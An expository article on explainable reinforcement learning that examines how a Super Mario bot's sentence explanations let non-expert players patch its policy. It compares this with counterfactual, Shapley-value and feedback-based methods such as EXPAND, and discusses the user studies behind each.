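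In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. The agent played worse, by varying amounts, while the highlighting stayed almost the same. Changes in the highlighting were at most weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). They also collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three.

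The Mario bot reports associations as reasons, which is common. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most methods that divide a prediction among its features measure associations, which reveal causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

There are more principled ways to choose the features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses a game-theory rule for sharing credit among contributors to explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

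A feature's Shapley value can differ from a count of how often the feature appears. In an invented example, the bot runs right with probability 0.5 when neither of two features is known. Learning that a square is air leaves the probability unchanged, whether or not the other feature is known, so the square's Shapley value is 0. Learning that there are coins above Mario raises the probability to 0.9 in both cases, so the coins' Shapley value is 0.4. A count would favour the square, because air is common.

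The Mario bot's "why didn't" answers come closer to this standard than its "why" sentence. One answer is that the bot would have jumped if a square had held a pipe. Anyone able to edit the game could check this by changing that one feature.

### More rigorous counterfactuals

Newer methods look for such changes systematically. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from the current state, changes one feature by one step and checks what the policy would do. If the action stays the same, the search continues from the new state. This produces a region of connected states in which the agent would act the same way, along with the smallest changes that would make it act differently. The results describe the policy exactly because the method queries the policy itself instead of a simpler imitation.

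They tried it on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. A fully trained agent's decision to pick up the passenger held in just three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should, because a pickup works only when the two are in the same place. In another state, the agent chose to drive south, and that decision held across 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north in that state, and any change to the state altered its choice.

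The full search can become slow when the region is large, but a search for one-step changes would be quick even for the Mario bot. With the variables counted earlier, a state has at most 37 neighbours: 27 that change a terrain square, 4 that move the enemy one step and 6 that flip a yes/no variable. Some of those neighbours might never occur in a level, in which case the validity condition fails. Elashkin and Grumberg accept this and deliberately include states the agent could never reach in play.

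In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate a picture of the state in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. A world model is a learned transition model, here a neural network that predicts the next image from the current one and an action. The researchers train a second network on the same experience in reverse order to predict the previous image from the next one. To explain why the agent didn't take some action, they use the first network to predict where that action would have led, then use the second to work backwards to a situation that could have come before it.

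This is one of the few methods that researchers have tested for its effect on people's understanding. Seventy participants watched an agent in a Minecraft-like world fail to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. All saw a video and four snapshots. Those who also saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took no longer. The hardest change to identify was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need; 27% identified it with the pictures and 3% without.

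The task was easier than it would be with an ordinary agent because the researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging world. They did this so that the generated picture would largely show the original layout and participants could look for what was different. As described, the method also doesn't place the agent in the imagined state to check that it would take the desired action. Participants only diagnosed the failure. The researchers suggest that users could then rearrange the agent's surroundings, since ordinary users can't retrain it, but the study didn't test this.

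*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports that earlier work on alternative states was limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. The paper applies four methods to a less game-like task, in which an agent moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Each method was used to find a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. All four succeeded for 99% of the 100 decisions tested.

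One of the four methods trains a network to generate the alternative state. Preparation took around 16 hours, after which each explanation took less than a millisecond, but 18% of the states were impossible, for example because a station held more bicycles than it had room for. The other three methods search among states that the agent can reach. They produced no impossible states, but each explanation took between 35 and 191 seconds, which would be a long wait for someone in the middle of a game. The method that changed the fewest features still changed about 12 of the state's 38 on average, and the network changed about 26. The Mario bot's answer changes only one, which makes it far easier to turn into a correction.

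Other methods change the agent's actions rather than the state. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's actual sequence of actions with an alternative one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to actions that can take any value on a scale, such as insulin doses. Their method takes a record of the agent's doses and looks for a sequence that would have earned more reward while staying as close as possible to the original. In one example from a diabetes simulator, small changes to an hour of doses raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7. A user can also fix the dose for certain situations, as a doctor's prescription might. The method suggests how the agent could have done better, but doesn't explain why it chose its original doses.

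*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of explanation for an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. Language models choose a tool for each question and describe the result. The tools include Shapley values for the features and a breakdown of the expected reward by component and by time, which can be compared between the agent's plan and an alternative. The Mario bot's goal slot lacks that comparison. In one case, the level in a tank first moved the wrong way, and a user might have wanted the agent to do the opposite. In simulation, doing the opposite helped that tank at once but made the same problem worse in another tank and reduced overall performance.

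Neither these two studies nor the bicycle study tested whether the explanations helped users. Dong and colleagues mention earlier work by Amitai and colleagues in which users watched videos of alternative actions in a driving simulation. So the methods have been used outside games, but only in other simulations.

Another approach changes the policy itself. *BXRL* (2026) describes a technique by Deshmukh and colleagues that looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level. In a driving task, it might show that the agent would collide far less often if it slowed down instead of speeding up when another vehicle was close ahead, and otherwise drove as before. Such an explanation also serves as a proposed repair. But several policies may reach the target with equally small changes, and the technique can return any of them.

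## How an edited explanation changes the Super Mario bot

When a player edits the bot's sentence, the program turns the new wording into a short training exercise. The bot practises the corrected behaviour in a small environment built for the purpose, and the program then writes the result into the bot's policy as a patch.

The table shows how the program uses each of the player's choices from the collision described at the start.

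| Slot | The player's choice | What the program uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The closest enemy's horizontal and vertical distance | The situation to practise, and the states where the patch will apply |
| Action | Jump right | The first thing the bot tries |
| Goal | Kill an enemy | The only reward during practice |

The poster by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi shows a similar correction, in which Mario jumps on the spot. The corrected sentence still describes the action as certainly safe, but the player's choice of words doesn't affect whether the jump is safe.

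### Practice in the testbed

Training in the small environment, or testbed, follows five rules:

1. For the first steps, the bot takes the action that the player suggested.
2. At each later step, it takes a random action with probability ψ (the Greek letter psi). Otherwise it does what its old policy would do.
3. It earns reward only for reaching the player's goal.
4. ψ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 after each failure.
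5. Exploration stops after three successes.

Without the forced start, the bot would rarely find the player's idea. With ten actions and ψ at 0.2, it would pick any particular action that its old policy avoids on only 2% of steps, and would pick it three times in a row about eight times in a million.

After the forced start, the old policy still makes most of the decisions, and each failure reduces its share. The table gives the chance that the bot's actions match its old policy for five steps in a row. The figures hold if random choices are spread evenly over the ten actions, so that one in ten matches the old policy by chance.

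| Failures so far | ψ | Chance of five steps that match the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 2% |

After 16 failures, ψ would reach 1 and the bot would act entirely at random. The increase helps if the old policy keeps making the attempt fail, for example by running Mario into the enemy as soon as he lands. It hurts if success depends on a series of moves that the old policy already makes correctly, because each failure makes the bot less likely to complete the series.

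The search ends after three successes, but that doesn't show that the new behaviour is reliable. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, the bot would average three successes in ten attempts. The finished patch may do better than those attempts because it no longer includes the random actions.

Practice could in principle repair either of the two causes of a mistake described earlier, a faulty reward or a faulty transition model. The patch step reuses HRLB^2, a model-based solver that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had chosen for *MarioMix* because it let them change the reward without retraining the bot each time. It can do this because a transition model describes what follows each action, whatever the reward is. A bot that runs into enemies to collect coins may therefore need only a new goal. A bot whose model wrongly predicts that running is safe also needs new experience, and the attempts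 in the testbed supply some. Most of that experience concerns jumping, though, because the player told the bot to try jumping. The bot could learn that jumping works and still overestimate its chances when it runs.

The single reward is misspecified if the player wants Mario to survive but takes that for granted and asks only for a kill. Suppose one way of jumping kills the enemy 90% of the time but drops Mario into a chasm half the time, while another kills it 80% of the time with no danger. If the only reward is 1 for a kill, the first jump is worth 0.9 and the second 0.8, so the bot learns to favour the first. Adding the earlier example's penalty of 10 for dying would make them worth −4.1 and 0.8.

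### Merging the patch with the old policy

The program merges the policy and the value function in different ways. If π_fix and V_fix are the policy and value function from the testbed, then:

π_new(s) = π_fix(s) if state s matches the player's condition, and π(s) otherwise

V_new(s) = V(s) + 0.1 × V_fix(s)

In matching states, the new policy completely replaces the old one, but the value function changes only slightly. A state with a value of 100 for the old bot and 50 in the testbed ends up with a value of 105. V covers everything in the original reward, while V_fix covers only the player's goal, so their sum is not the patched bot's expected total reward.

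We can infer how the edit affects the bot's next explanation from the way the bot fills each slot. The action slot should change at once, because it comes from the policy. The feature slots may not show the player's reason. The bot takes them from states of similar value, so for the state above it would now search states with values between 99.75 and 110.25, instead of between 95 and 105. That search doesn't prioritize the features the player chose, so the bot could jump because a player told it how to respond to an enemy, but give a square of air as the reason.

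The goal in the explanation could also differ from the goal in the player's sentence. A jump to the right that kills an enemy also makes progress through the level, and if progress earns more reward than the kill, the explanation will give progress as the goal. The word for likelihood will change only if practice has altered the transition model.

The "why didn't" answers seem to follow the patch more closely. In the poster's example, the corrected bot's answer was that a change in the enemy's vertical distance would have made it run right. The merge rule predicts this answer because the player's condition included that distance. Changing it takes the state outside the patch and returns control to the old policy.

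The same answers also describe the bot's risk of dying, and this part is harder to interpret. Before the correction, the bot reported that it was more likely to die if it didn't run right. Afterwards, it reported that it was more likely to die if it didn't jump. Practice may have corrected its estimates, or the answers may simply present whichever action the policy contains as safer. Telling which is true would require the estimated risks of both actions before and after the correction.

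### How many states one correction covers

A patch has to apply beyond the exact moment when the player paused the game, or the bot would die at the next enemy. The features in the edited reason determine how broadly the patch applies.

The earlier count of 822 million states assumed four possible values for each terrain square. The bot's variable table allows only three, which makes 3⁹ × 7² × 2⁶ states, or about 61.7 million. A condition that fixes both enemy distances matches one state in 49, or about 1.26 million states. These totals come from simple multiplication, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi do not report them. Many of the states can never occur in a level, so the patch could apply to much more or much less than 1 in 49 of the situations that Mario actually meets.

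If the bot kept the cliff variable from *MarioMix*, half of the 1.26 million states that match the condition have a cliff in front of Mario. A player who corrects the bot on flat ground has therefore also told it to jump right when Mario is at the edge of a cliff and an enemy stands at the same distance. Adding "no cliff ahead" to the condition would prevent this and reduce the match to one state in 98, but the player would have to think of cliffs while looking at a scene without one.

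The same condition can also be too narrow. If the enemy is one step closer, the state no longer matches and the bot follows its old policy. The distances change as Mario moves, so the state can stop matching mid-jump, which returns control to the old policy.

*MarioMix* limited each playing style by place instead. Designers divided a level into three, five or ten segments and gave each segment its own policy, which took over when Mario got there. The policy governed everything in its segment, including cliffs, and had no effect elsewhere. Both professional developers who tried the tool preferred five segments to three because three gave them too little control. They also wanted more control over where the segments began and ended. A place is easier to see on the screen than a condition on several variables, but a correction tied to a place can't carry over to a similar enemy in another level.

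The same difficulty arises outside games. In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "reach" to mean the set of situations to which a correction should apply. In their example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If the laptop is later moved to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

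The Mario player names the features that matter, which removes some of this ambiguity. The robot in *CRAFT* is told only whether an action was acceptable, so it has to infer which features matter. It assigns a weight to each of about 1,800 possible rules. After each verdict, it multiplies the weight of every rule that predicted the verdict by 0.95 and every other weight by 0.05, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose "away from the laptop" and "away from the edge" are the only rules left and have equal weights. After one verdict on which they disagree, the correct rule has 95% of the weight. The first "not there" doesn't change their relative weights, because both rules predict it.

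Because rules can be wrong, the robot also stores individual cases. If it has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it uses that verdict. Otherwise it combines the stored cases, the rules and a simple statistical model, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted past verdicts. Programs supplied all the verdicts in tests of this method. On 150 simulated sites with fixed rules, the robot took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs in new scenes, compared with 15.1 using stored cases alone. In a mix of new and repeated scenes, it took 6.9, compared with 9.4 using stored cases alone. When the hidden rule changed without warning and scenes recurred, the method did slightly worse than stored cases alone because it relied on verdicts given under the old rule.

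Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that could ask for help when it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that an action was acceptable. It asked fewer questions and took fewer wrong actions than a memory-only version that could also ask for help. The Mario bot doesn't have this option. If it did, it could ask whether the player meant a correction to cover cliffs before first applying the patch beside one, so the player wouldn't have to foresee every case.

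### Patches that conflict

Suppose the player adds a second patch that makes Mario stop whenever there is a cliff ahead and a platform in a particular square. By the same count, this condition matches one state in six, including a sixth of the states that the first patch covers. In the roughly 210,000 states that both patches cover, the first requires Mario to jump and the second requires him to stand still.

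The merge rule replaces the policy in matching states, so if the program applies it to each patch in turn, the newer patch will override the older one in states that match both. The player then loses part of an earlier correction without warning. Giving the older patch priority would be no better, since the new correction would seem to have failed in those states.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers one way to organise such corrections. Users attach a condition to each piece of advice, such as turning right if there is an obstacle on the left, and the agent applies the advice in every state that meets the condition. To manage conflicting or incorrect advice, the system uses ripple-down rules, a method that lets people without engineering skills build up a set of rules one at a time. A person who disagrees with a rule's result adds an exception to that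 rule, and the program checks the exception only when the original rule applies. For Mario, a player could add the exception "but stand still if there is a cliff ahead" to the rule "jump right if the enemy is at this distance". The jump rule would still apply everywhere else, and the player could see how the two corrections were related.

Engineers can avoid overlaps entirely if they choose the states themselves. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) divides a controller's states into cells and calculates the new output as

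π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_r(x) × Δ_r

Here π₀ is the old controller, Δ_r is the correction for cell r, and the guard g_r(x) is 1 if state x lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. At most one guard is 1 at a time, so two corrections can't apply at once. Outside the repaired cells, the output is unchanged. The repair procedure selects the cells, but a player who describes situations in words will produce conditions that overlap.

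Even patches that share no states can interfere, because one may lead Mario into states where the other does harm. The best recent measurements of such side effects come from language-model agents, whose patches are additions to their written instructions. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), developers added a series of patches to an agent that worked on spreadsheets. One patch turned 57 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, and another fixed 26 tasks and broke 46. The patches had not targeted any of the tasks they broke. A Mario patch should do less such damage, because it changes the bot's action only in matching states, whereas a new instruction can affect how a language model handles any task.

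Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, therefore judge each patch by what it adds to the patches already in place. If π₀ is the original policy, P the accepted patches and a the new one, they calculate

Δ(a | P) = V(π₀ with P and a) − V(π₀ with P)

where V is the average score on a set of test tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original policy scores 0.50, patch A alone raises this to 0.60 and patch B alone raises it to 0.58, but the two together score 0.55. B looks useful by itself and still costs 0.05 once A is in place. Mao and colleagues try the most promising patches first and keep each one only if neither the overall score nor a separate measure of correctness falls by more than a small allowance. Their agent writes automated workflows, and the method raised the share that passed validation by up to 23.1%. They also found a real case like the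 invented one, in which an edit that helped alone did harm in combination.

The Mario system already has most of what it needs for a similar check. It builds a testbed for every correction, so it could keep the old testbeds and run the bot through them after each new patch. If the bot failed a testbed it had passed before, the program could show the player which earlier correction had stopped working. This would catch conflicts between corrections, but not worse play in parts of the game that nobody had corrected.

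### Changes that patches cannot make

A patch can only modify an existing policy. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi name this as a limitation because patches suit bugs and small adjustments but make it difficult to change the bot's behaviour as a whole. If each patch's condition fixed both enemy distances, a player who wanted the bot to jump constantly would need 49 patches to cover every combination. Broader conditions would require fewer patches but would also overwrite more of what the bot does well.

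For changes on that scale, *MarioMix* is a better starting point. Its designers wrote 11 reward functions to produce different playing styles, which varied in speed and in whether the bot tried to kill enemies or avoid them. A user could search for a style by picking a clip or by playing the game. If the user played, the tool looked for bots that used each action and visited each state about as often as the user had. Combining the two tools would let a user choose a base policy this way and then patch its remaining faults.

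The menus also limit players to the goals they contain. The poster reports that some users couldn't make all the changes they wanted, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi propose letting players create goals from any element on the screen. A player could then point at a pipe and tell the bot to land on it. The solver could probably handle such a goal, since it can assign a reward to any state or action, but the state would need a variable that distinguishes that pipe from the rest of the scenery.

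The bot's designers wrote its variables by hand, which restricts corrections even more than it restricts explanations. A player may see that the bot should jump only at enemies moving towards Mario. If no variable records an enemy's direction, the player can't include it in the condition, and the patch will also apply to enemies walking away. Adding direction later as a yes/no variable would double the number of nominal states to about 123 million, and the bot would have no past experience that distinguishes the two kinds of enemy.

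Newer systems let the user's words change the features themselves. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes one such system, FLEX. In one example, a robot arm is carrying coffee and a person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it writes code for a new one, such as the distance to the laptop. It then checks whether the person meant something broader and may extend the feature to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that don't matter to the task, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature.

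In seven simulated navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and did worst where the task required broadening a feature or removing an irrelevant one. Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, and rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance and interpreting their corrections as they intended.

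FLEX extends a correction using the language model's common sense. Its developers found that this works for widely shared preferences but works poorly for personal or counterintuitive ones. This seriously limits it in a game, where one player may want Mario to avoid every enemy and another may want him to chase them. FLEX also ignores any information about degree, so it would use "stay even further away from the laptop" only to identify which feature matters, and the required distance would have to come from the demonstrations.

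## What thirteen users achieved with the Super Mario bot

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested their system on 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning. Eight of them came from computer science and probably had some practice at finding bugs in ordinary programs.

The researchers built a level in which the unpatched bot fails at three points. B1 is the collision with an enemy described earlier, and B2 and B3 stop the bot elsewhere in the level. The researchers asked the participants to get the bot through the level and to make at least one change to its style of play. The style change didn't have to fix anything. For example, a player might want Mario to stop and kill an enemy that he could safely have run past.

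### Repairs and changes of style

Twelve of the 13 participants got the bot through the level. That is a high success rate for non-experts, but the group is too small to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to nearly 100%.

The three repairs took 24.67 minutes on average. The program needed about 5 to 30 seconds to compute a patch, so even ten patches would take at most five of those minutes. Users spent most of the time watching the bot, going back to the moment before a failure, asking about its choice, editing the sentence and watching again. An explanation that led them to the right edit sooner could therefore save much more time than computing patches faster.

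Reaching the end of a level once doesn't show that a repair is reliable. Suppose a patched bot gets past each of the three trouble spots 80% of the time. It will finish only 51% of its runs, but a player who watches two runs has a 76% chance of seeing at least one success. The participants tended to be overconfident about their updates, so some of them might well have stopped after seeing one success.

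The style changes went less well. Eight participants made every change they wanted, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi attribute the other five's difficulties to the fixed list of goals. The researchers had chosen the faults, so they could make sure the menus offered a way to repair them, but participants chose their own style changes and judged the results by their own taste. Eight out of 13 is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to personalise a working bot.

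Nine of the 13 participants preferred "why didn't" questions to "why" questions. The programmers Ko and Myers observed also asked mostly "why didn't" questions. In the Mario interface, the answer to a "why didn't" question may name a feature that the player can use in an edit. Still, if all 13 participants had chosen by coin toss, nine or more would have picked "why didn't" about 13% of the time.

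### Retraining with a different reward

The usual remedy for unwanted behaviour is to change the reward and retrain the agent. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight bots with reshaped rewards. Each took three to seven hours to train, and even the six that improved still showed behaviour B1.

Comparing minutes with hours somewhat exaggerates the advantage of patches, because a computer can retrain a bot overnight unattended, while patching needs a person throughout. But retraining also requires someone to design a new reward, which takes knowledge the participants lacked, and then wait hours to see whether it works. A player can test a patch in a minute or two and try something else if it fails.

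Each bot either lost both B2 and B3 or kept both. This suggests the two faults are related, though the six successful rewards may also just have resembled one another.

The researchers blamed the reward for B2 and B3 and the transition model for B1. The evidence is stronger for B2 and B3, because the faults disappeared when the researchers changed the suspected cause. For B1 they have only a series of failed attempts, and a missing variable could also explain those. For example, the bot's variables might not show whether an enemy is walking towards Mario or away from him. If running is fatal only when the enemy is approaching, and that happens in one encounter out of 20, the bot will correctly estimate that running is safe 95% of the time. With the rewards and jumping odds used at the start, it will run, even if the penalty for dying rises from 10 to 100. More practice wouldn't help either,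 because the estimate is already right on average and the bot would need a new variable to improve on it.

To tell these explanations apart, one could make Mario run in the B1 situation a hundred times and count the deaths. If he died much more often than the model predicted, the model would be wrong about that situation. One could then add the new experience to the model and compute a new policy with the original reward. If B1 disappeared, the researchers' diagnosis would be right. If it persisted, the variables would be the next possible cause to check.

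Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call for more work on the causes of such faults. A user who can change only the reward could keep adjusting it for days without removing a fault like B1.

### What the explanations contributed

All 13 participants had the bot's explanations, so the study can't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the menus and patches. Anyone who sees Mario run into an enemy can tell that he should have jumped, and could enter that correction in the same menus without reading the bot's explanation. The explanations may have helped by showing people which features the bot could recognise, but they may also have misled people, since the bot's sentence for B1 left out the coins that trigger the fault.

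People and agents may complete a task without any explanation, which Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list as a general drawback of judging explanations by task performance. The EluciDebug study shows that a comparison group can change the conclusion considerably. In one of its comparisons, the people who could only label messages had the more accurate classifiers.

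*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) describes a study design that would suit the Mario bot. Participants taught an agent to navigate a grid by demonstrating routes, and after every five valid demonstrations they saw a score for the agent's performance. One group also saw example routes that explained what the agent had learned so far. The other group saw such routes only after they had finished teaching. Both groups predicted the agent's actions and goals after the first and last sets of demonstrations, so the researchers could measure understanding as well as teaching. In a Mario version, both groups would have the same menus and patches, but only one could ask the bot questions.

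Players also learn a good deal just by watching the bot, so explanations should be compared with replays as well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) includes a similar comparison in a study with a real robot arm. Before giving corrective demonstrations, participants received no feedback, watched the robot act, or read an explanation of which feature it was uncertain about. If Mario players did as well after a replay as after an explanation, the sentence template would add little to the repair.

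Such a study would need more people. If 13 others had tried to repair the bot without explanations, the difference would have passed the usual 5% threshold on Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small groups, only if six or fewer of them had succeeded. A real but moderate benefit, such as 12 successes against nine, would have been indistinguishable from chance.

### Ratings and performance

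Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that the participants felt comfortable using the system. The evidence that its explanations were clear and useful also comes from participants' own ratings. Some of the percentages published for the open-ended questions can't be shares of 13 people, so they can't be converted into numbers of participants.

Using a simulated car on a motorway, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) found in *ACTER* that people can rate an explanation highly without learning more from it. ACTER starts from a crash and searches for changes to the car's last few actions that would have prevented it. It gives priority to small, recent changes that would still work if the other vehicles behaved a little differently. It found at least one way to prevent the crash in 89% of cases, and 2.36 ways on average, so a user could choose between, say, slowing down and changing lanes.

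Gajcin and Dusparic divided 60 people into two groups and showed each person ten crashes with explanations. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to work out both the action to change and its replacement.

| | Told what to do instead | Told only which action to change |
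|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Found a way to prevent the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

If the groups were equal in size, each gave 270 answers, and they differed by one correct answer on the first task and four on the second. Yet the people who received the fuller explanations rated them significantly more useful, detailed and actionable. They also reported more confidence in their understanding of the car, which Gajcin and Dusparic call "a worrying discovery" because such users may rely on a system they don't understand.

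So good ratings from 13 people can't make up for the missing comparison. The Mario explanations may still have been useful, since the drivers had a harder task. They had to reason about several moves at once and no longer had an explanation in front of them.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend testing what people can do with an explanation. Researchers can ask participants to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or identify a change in the state that would make it act differently. They can also time the answers, though times vary a lot for other reasons. These tests don't work if the explanation contains the answer, and the Mario bot's sentence includes both the action and the goal. A researcher could avoid this problem by explaining one moment and then asking about another.

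Unlike one-way explanations, two-way explanations also let researchers test whether people understand the scope of their own corrections. After making a correction, the player could look at ten scenes from the game and mark those where they expect it to take effect. A player who forgot about cliffs would mark the wrong scenes.

The Mario study did at least include an objective result, whether the bot finished the level. Many papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents involve no users. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers it covered.

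### Later work

Neither researcher appears to have repeated or extended the experiment. The *Christian Arzate Cruz* page on dblp, a database of computer science papers, lists publications up to 2025. Those after 2021 deal with virtual reality, touch and muscle-based interfaces, and robots that express empathy. Igarashi's own list, *International Publications by Takeo Igarashi*, also runs to 2025 and contains no follow-up. A talk outline on Arzate Cruz's website still includes natural-language templates as a "two-way communication method" but gives no new results.

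The closest related experiment is in a University of Turku master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence And User Experience* (Sula, 2024). Sula added a chat window to the Mario AI Framework, an open-source version of the game. The window keeps a readable, searchable record of an agent's decisions and accepts simple commands. Sula expected this information to help people judge how intelligent an agent was and notice when its reasoning was wrong.

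Sula collected 65 responses to a survey in which people rated agents with and without the chat. The agents were fakes, so Sula could check whether people's judgements were accurate. The chat lowered people's average confidence, especially among those who knew the game very well. ACTER had the opposite effect, perhaps because the chat's messages gave experienced players something to doubt. The chat otherwise had little effect on ratings. People who spent longer studying the material judged the agents more accurately. The survey measured how people judged the agents, not whether explanations help anyone repair one.

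## Two systems in which the person explains the correction

In two other systems, EXPAND and ITERS, the person explains the correction, but the agent, unlike the Mario bot, gives no reasons for its actions.

In both systems, the explanation turns one correction into many training examples, much as CAIPI does for classifiers. Suppose a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to fetch a red passenger while a blue passenger is also waiting, and the taxi wrongly drives left. A trainer who says only "bad" leaves the agent to guess what made the move bad. If the trainer also marks the taxi, the red passenger and the destination as relevant, the program can put the blue passenger in any of the other 22 cells and still label driving left as bad. Only the marked objects stay the same across the 22 scenes, so the agent has to connect the label with them.

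CAIPI's users mark the details that should not have counted, whereas users of EXPAND and ITERS mark the ones that should, and the program treats everything else as irrelevant. Forgetting a detail therefore does more harm in EXPAND and ITERS. A CAIPI user who overlooks an irrelevant detail leaves an existing fault in place. But if a wall blocks the taxi's way to the right and the trainer doesn't mark it, the program will vary the wall as well, and the agent will learn something false from some of the copies.

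EXPAND and ITERS attach only the person's verdict to an altered game scene and never continue the game from it. Altering the scene would also change what happens next, but the agent learns the consequences of its actions from ordinary play.

### EXPAND: a verdict and a set of boxes

Guan and colleagues designed EXPAND for agents that take images of a game as input. Their agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that uses the last four frames to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Every few games, a trainer watches a replay, presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and puts boxes around the relevant objects. Object-detection software draws most of the boxes, so the trainer mainly removes the irrelevant ones. To allow for delays in the trainer's feedback, the program applies each key press to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

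The verdicts enter training through an advantage loss. A loss is a number that measures an error, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, best action)

which is zero for the action the agent ranks first and negative for all others. When the trainer calls an action good, its advantage should be zero, and the loss is the amount by which it falls short. When the trainer calls an action bad and the agent ranks it first, the loss is its lead over the runner-up plus a margin of 0.05.

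Suppose the taxi values driving left at 0.80, driving right at 0.70 and everything else lower. A "bad" for left gives a loss of 0.80 − 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.15, and a "good" for right gives a loss of 0.10. After the "bad", training lowers the value of left or raises the value of right until left no longer has the highest value. A "bad" therefore promotes whichever action the agent ranked second, which may be no better.

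The boxes determine what the program does with the image. For each judged image x, it makes five copies and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount each time:

x′ = M × x + (1 − M) × G(x)

M is 1 for pixels inside a box and 0 elsewhere, and G(x) is the blurred image. The formula printed in the paper swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the marked objects, but Guan and colleagues describe the version given here. They preferred blurring to blacking out because a black patch can add information, as in their taxi game, where the destination is a black square. Making 12 copies instead of five brought little further benefit.

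The program computes the advantage loss on the copies as well as the original, so the agent has to get the verdict right without a clear view of the blue passenger. It also adds an invariance loss:

L_I = the average of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all copies and all actions

Here s′ is the state with its unmarked regions blurred. Suppose blurring the blue passenger, which the trainer left unmarked, lowers the value of driving left from 0.80 to 0.30. Then 0.50 of that value depended on the passenger, and training reduces that dependence. The invariance loss has a tenth of the weight of the advantage loss. Guan and colleagues also found that each use of the copies improved on plain verdicts by itself, and that the two together worked best.

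The invariance loss assumes that Q doesn't depend on anything the trainer leaves unmarked. Q includes all future reward, though, so it can depend on things that don't affect the current choice. While the taxi is fetching its passenger, the destination doesn't affect which way it should drive, and a trainer could reasonably leave it unmarked. But with the discount factor of 0.99 that Guan and colleagues used, a reward of 1 for the drop-off is worth 0.95 if it is five steps away and 0.86 if it is 15 steps away. The invariance loss would treat this real difference as an error. The taxi experiment avoided the problem because the simulated trainer always marked the destination.

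### What the boxes contributed

In most of the tests, a previously trained agent supplied the verdicts and a hand-written program drew the boxes. Guan and colleagues used five tasks: the taxi game (Pixel-Taxi) and the Atari games Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND learned near-optimal play from about 35% fewer samples than agents that received only verdicts. Because the trainer gave feedback at fixed intervals, EXPAND also needed correspondingly less feedback.

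In Enduro, a driving game, EXPAND needed 80,000 samples to score consistently over 60, while DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that uses verdicts without explanations, needed 120,000. DQN-TAMER also learns from the verdicts in a different way, so the gap doesn't measure the value of explanations alone. A version of EXPAND without the boxes makes a fairer comparison. The full system clearly beat it in every task except Montezuma's Revenge, where the two did equally well.

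When the researchers blurred whole images or cropped them at random, the agent did no better than with plain verdicts, and in some tasks it did worse. Having more images therefore doesn't explain the benefit by itself.

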